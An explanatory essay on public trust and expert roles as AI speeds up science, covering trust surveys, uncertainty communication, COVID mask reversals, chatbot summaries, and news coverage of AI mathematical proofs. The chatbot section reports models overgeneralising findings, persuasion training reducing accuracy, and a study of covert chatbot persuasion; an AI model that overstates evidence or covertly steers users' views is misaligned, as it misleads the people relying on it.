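Specialists can still have plenty of work after AI surpasses them at solving problems. The Yang–Mills panel judged whether a theorem meant what OpenAI claimed and whether earlier work was credited fairly. The cryptographers assessed how a new algorithm affected systems already in use. For now, specialists also make most of the decisions about which questions matter, and they run the experiments that give AI systems a track record.

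Some roles depend on accountability as much as ability. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician David Holmes lists what people expect of an author, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and being embarrassed if someone finds a mistake. He says a language model cannot fulfil all these roles. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, has begun to separate them. Someone has to take responsibility for each paper, often under the label "Contributed by", and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

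These jobs still require people who know the subject well, so fields that rely on AI will probably have to reserve some work for people to keep up their skills. Aviation offers a precedent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that constant autopilot use was weakening their ability to recover from an emergency. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors to read a random tenth of scans before they see the AI's answer. This would keep the doctors in practice and let the hospital measure how often they and the AI disagree. Once the patients' outcomes were known, the hospital could also check which of them was right.

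## Public understanding and trust when science changes fast

Unlike specialists, most people can't test an AI system before they rely on it, and they learn about new results from a headline, a doctor or a chatbot.

Non-scientists can know findings, such as that dexamethasone helps COVID-19 patients on ventilators. They can also understand how scientists reach findings, such as why a randomised trial is better evidence than a doctor's impression. And they can have warranted trust, which means believing the people who report results in proportion to how reliable those people are. The trust that some readers placed in the Surgisphere papers was unwarranted.

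People can't learn about findings as fast as AI produces them. Someone who read about one result a day would need two years to get through the manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. Understanding of methods goes out of date much more slowly, because the reason for comparing a drug with a placebo is the same for every drug. People do occasionally need to learn about other methods, such as proof assistants, which few had any reason to know about before 2026. Warranted trust may keep pace best, because someone who knows that a source is careful can use that knowledge to judge any number of its reports. But the source has to make clear which reports are firm, and people have to notice if it becomes less careful.

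### How much people trust scientists and AI

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent survey, found that most people in most countries trust scientists. The 71,922 respondents' average trust score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, based on 12 questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness. Respondents were least positive about openness, and only 42% thought that scientists pay attention to other people's views. The researchers warn that distrust among even a small minority could affect how policymakers use evidence. They collected the answers in 2022 and 2023, before AI had produced major results in mathematics.

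*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 U.S. adults from October 2025. The survey asked how much confidence people had in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". The table shows the percentage who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" in this and earlier surveys.

| Survey | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
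|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| November 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 |
| December 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 |

Figures from other surveys differ partly because the questions differ. In Verasight's *How much trust people place in science and scientists* (2026), 68% of 1,000 American adults at least somewhat agreed that they "trust science and scientists". That is lower than Pew's 77%, but Verasight offered a neutral answer, which 19% chose, and only 14% disagreed. SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) describes a February survey of 1,650 adults, who had significantly more confidence in the agencies' career scientists than in the agencies' leaders.

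Americans are warier of AI than of scientists. In a June 2025 Pew survey of 5,023 adults, half were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. These figures can't be compared directly with those for scientists, because the question about scientists was about their motives and this one was about feelings towards a technology. Neither shows how far people would believe a result that an AI system found and scientists then checked.

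### Stating uncertainty

Admitting uncertainty does not reduce trust on average, although scientists sometimes leave uncertainty out because they fear losing trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies, 23 had found no significant effect either way.

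Giving a numerical range does little harm to public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that ranges had only a minor effect on trust in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people. Adding a range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in its source.

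Open disagreement between experts damages trust more than shared uncertainty does. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which some people read that half of experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. They tended to trust the source less than people who read that all the experts agreed the link was uncertain. This makes new AI results hard to report without losing trust, because experts often disagree about them at first and an honest reporter has to say so.

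*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people read either a persuasive or a balanced message about COVID-19 vaccines or nuclear power. Those who started out neutral or sceptical trusted the balanced message more. Officials who leave out the drawbacks may therefore mainly reassure people who already agree.

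Admitting uncertainty does the most to preserve trust when a finding is later overturned. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues showed 800 people a fictitious health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. Some versions expressed no doubt. Others admitted uncertainty, and some of these gave a reason, such as how few people had received the vaccine so far. When everyone then read new evidence that the statement was wrong, people who had been warned of the uncertainty lost less trust in the authority. Explaining the uncertainty also did not seem to harm trust, a finding Charlotte Dries discusses in an interview for Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

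It is reasonable for people to trust an agency less after it reverses a firm statement. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 90% chance that an agency is competent. A competent agency's firm statements turn out wrong 5% of the time, and an incompetent agency's statements, firm or tentative, turn out wrong 40% of the time. After one reversal of a firm statement, the reader should lower the 90% to 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.04), or about 53%. If the agency had called the statement tentative, and a competent agency's tentative statements are wrong 30% of the time, the reader should lower it only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.04), or about 87%. An agency could try to exploit this by calling everything tentative, but then its statements would be of little use.

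The experiment tested a single reversal, which came minutes after the original statement. People who see ten reversals a year may react differently, even if each comes with a warning.

### Mask advice in 2020

In early 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the WHO discouraged the public from wearing masks. The US Surgeon General tweeted on 29 February that masks were not effective for the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. By then there was more evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus.

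Officials changed their early advice on masks partly because of new evidence, but they had also been trying to save masks for hospitals. *Cooperation in the Time of COVID* cites the early advice as perhaps the most notable case of inaccurate information from scientists during the pandemic. Admitting uncertainty protects an agency if the evidence changes, but not if people later learn that it had another reason for its advice.

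People still followed the new advice after the CDC reversed its position. In a national survey that was under way at the time, reported mask wearing rose by about 12 percentage points after the change. Confidence in scientists also held up at first. Pew's April 2020 survey, which began 17 days after the reversal, found slightly more confidence than in January 2019. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of people with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists rose from 35% in 2019 to 43% in April 2020, then fell to 29% by December 2021.

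Most of the later fall was among Republicans, whose confidence in scientists dropped by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, while Democrats' hardly changed. If the reversal on masks had been the main cause, confidence would probably have fallen earlier and in both parties. But the early crisis may have temporarily raised trust and hidden some of the damage, and people may have come to resent the reversal later, once masks had become a political issue.

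Experiments show that reminding people of changed advice can lower trust. Lab Manager's *Reminders of Ongoing Advances in Science Instill Trust in Changing Guidance* describes a survey in which Canadians and Americans first read about how COVID-19 guidance had either changed or stayed the same. Those reminded of changes rated health experts as less trustworthy and less expert. In a second study, with 1,399 people, the effect disappeared with a short warning that advice would change as the science advanced.

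Reversals by politicians also affect trust. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of deaths. Those also reminded that President Trump had played down the virus trusted the government less and were less likely to revise their own estimates.

Many people judged the CDC by what they already believed about masks. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* (Laurent-Simpson, 2023) examined comments on the agency's Facebook page from April 2020. Some commenters distrusted the agency because they thought its February advice was wrong, others because they thought the new advice was. These commenters are not typical of the public, but the study shows that an agency can lose trust with both its old and its new position.

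Restoring trust might not change what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* reports experiments with 3,761 participants that raised trust in science (β = 0.60). The effects on intentions to keep their distance, wash hands, wear a mask or get vaccinated were all between −0.06 and 0.01, and none was statistically significant.

### Telling people that scientists agree

People often underestimate how much scientists agree, so communicators have tried telling them the level of agreement. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues covered 43 experiments, mostly about climate change and genetically modified food. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the facts by only 0.12. A random person who saw the message would therefore give a higher estimate of agreement than a random person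 who didn't about 65% of the time, but would believe the facts more strongly only about 53% of the time. If the message had no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Small changes in belief can affect behavior. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. They told a random half of about 2,100 people the true figure. Over the following nine months, vaccination was roughly four percentage points higher in that group than in the other half.

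Messages that tell the public what experts agree on require a consensus, and there isn't one yet for most new AI results. Such messages also repeat the experts' mistakes. In March 2020, an accurate message about what the WHO's advisers believed would have misled people about airborne transmission.

### Chatbots as a source of science

Chatbots can summarise a paper in seconds, but they may overstate its findings. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original papers or abstracts. The models often turned a limited finding into a general one, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such overgeneralisations. In the sleeping drug example, this would mean changing "patients who finished the trial slept longer" to "the drug improves sleep". The models overgeneralised more when they were asked to be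 accurate.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) came with an AI-generated summary that correctly included the caveat that nobody had independently verified the claim. This is only one example, but the summary was more cautious than the headline above it.

Chatbots can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with almost 77,000 British participants, found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company or government that trained a chatbot to win arguments might therefore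 get one that misleads people, even if it didn't intend to.

The evidence on hidden persuasion is more reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them it would do so. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Perhaps the topic seldom came up, or people paid little attention to remarks they had not asked for. Among 100 million users, a one-point shift would still be equivalent to a million people changing sides. Both findings are about politics and charity, so the effects on beliefs about science could be larger or smaller.

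Persuasion by AI can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. The model responded to the reasons each person gave, which a leaflet written for everyone can't do.

This is the best argument for fitting explanations to the reader. A 70-year-old who asks about the sleeping drug could learn that the second trial found a much smaller benefit, possibly because its patients were older. A statistician could ask what happened to the 14 people who dropped out. In experiments by David Markowitz (2024), readers understood research better from GPT-4's simple summaries than from the originals, and trusted the scientists more.

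Mistakes are harder to catch and correct in explanations tailored to each reader than in newspaper articles. Thousands of people read the same article, and any of them can report a mistake. If a chatbot gives each person a different answer, nobody else sees the error, and no correction reaches the person who read it. Developers could reduce the problem by having chatbots link every claim to a public source and by letting outsiders test the answers to common questions.

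### How reporters covered the AI mathematics

Readers can compare news coverage of the Riemann proof with the checks almost hour by hour. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026), published at 17:18 UTC on 20 November, reported that no independent mathematician had publicly validated the files. Andrew Sutherland had finished compiling the code 35 minutes earlier, but no kernel had yet rechecked all of it.

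Two kernels had already accepted the proof by 20:00, when The Straits Times published a story from the news agency AFP, but the story still said that nobody had independently verified the claim. It also quoted Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, who called the result probably the biggest thing ever to happen in mathematics but said he had not yet seen a manuscript.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) came out at about 04:36 UTC on 21 November, after Sutherland's main checks had all succeeded. It gave a good explanation of the difference between checking a proof and understanding it, quoting the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who did not yet understand the proof but thought it was very likely right because it had passed such a strict computer check. It also reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed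 the problem as unsolved.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof later that day. *The Guardian* reported that experts thought the claim checked out, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Other outlets were slower to treat the proof as confirmed. Two days after the certification, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still had "may" in its headline, and on 24 November Quanta Magazine called it a "claimed proof".

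The first headlines in this case were suitably cautious and some later ones were too cautious, although people usually worry that headlines exaggerate. Reporters are used to waiting months for a journal or an independent expert to confirm a result, and many probably did not know how much a successful check in Lean establishes. Their caution would have been right in stories about whether anyone understood the proof.

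Reporters had already corrected the opposite mistake. In August, Claude had raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, explained that this was a separate question and that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The article described the result fairly, but readers who took it as a forecast would have been surprised 100 days later.

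News of a correction to the October release reached general readers quickly, within three days. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, and Retraction Watch reported this the next day. By 10 October the withdrawals also appeared in the summary attached to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a *New York Times* story about mathematicians' reactions. A reader who saw only the first stories would still have missed the correction. These few articles are not a systematic sample, and they don't show what readers believed afterwards.

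### Living summaries, labels and slower announcements

A living summary is a review that its authors update whenever important new evidence appears. Cochrane has piloted such reviews, and during the pandemic a national team in Australia updated treatment guidelines for doctors as often as weekly. These projects showed that authors can keep a summary current if someone pays for the work. They did not test whether members of the public who read one end up better informed or more trusting than people who follow the news. The mask experiments suggest that a visible list of past changes is a risk because it could remind readers of reversals. A short notice at the top that the advice will change might prevent this.

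Tobias Wingen and colleagues found in 2022 that non-scientists rated findings from preprints about as credible as findings from reviewed journals, even when they knew which were which. They rated the preprints as less credible when they were given a brief explanation of what a preprint is, so a preprint label needs a brief explanation. Missing labels can also mislead people. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without a warning.

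Labels on AI results could show separately whether others have checked a result, whether specialists understand it and whether they generally accept it. On 23 November the Riemann proof would have been labelled "checked, not yet understood", which is clearer than "may have fallen". The preprint server Hexagon already requires contributors to disclose how much of a paper they understand. But nobody seems to have tested labels like these on the public, and they would be harder to apply in medicine, where a drug trial can pass one check and fail another.

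Delaying an announcement would let outside experts start checking a result before the public hears about it. According to the Associated Press, Alpöge made his discovery late on a Sunday and announced it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Outsiders needed about a day to check the code, so if a few had received it on Thursday, the first headlines could have reported a checked proof. A day's delay would do little for a new drug or a social science finding, which may take years to replicate. Longer delays also keep other specialists from looking for errors, a complaint mathematicians made about the Yang–Mills proof, and hold back results that people could use. Journals have long given reporters early copies of papers under embargo, but no experiment has compared what the public believes after fast and slow announcements.
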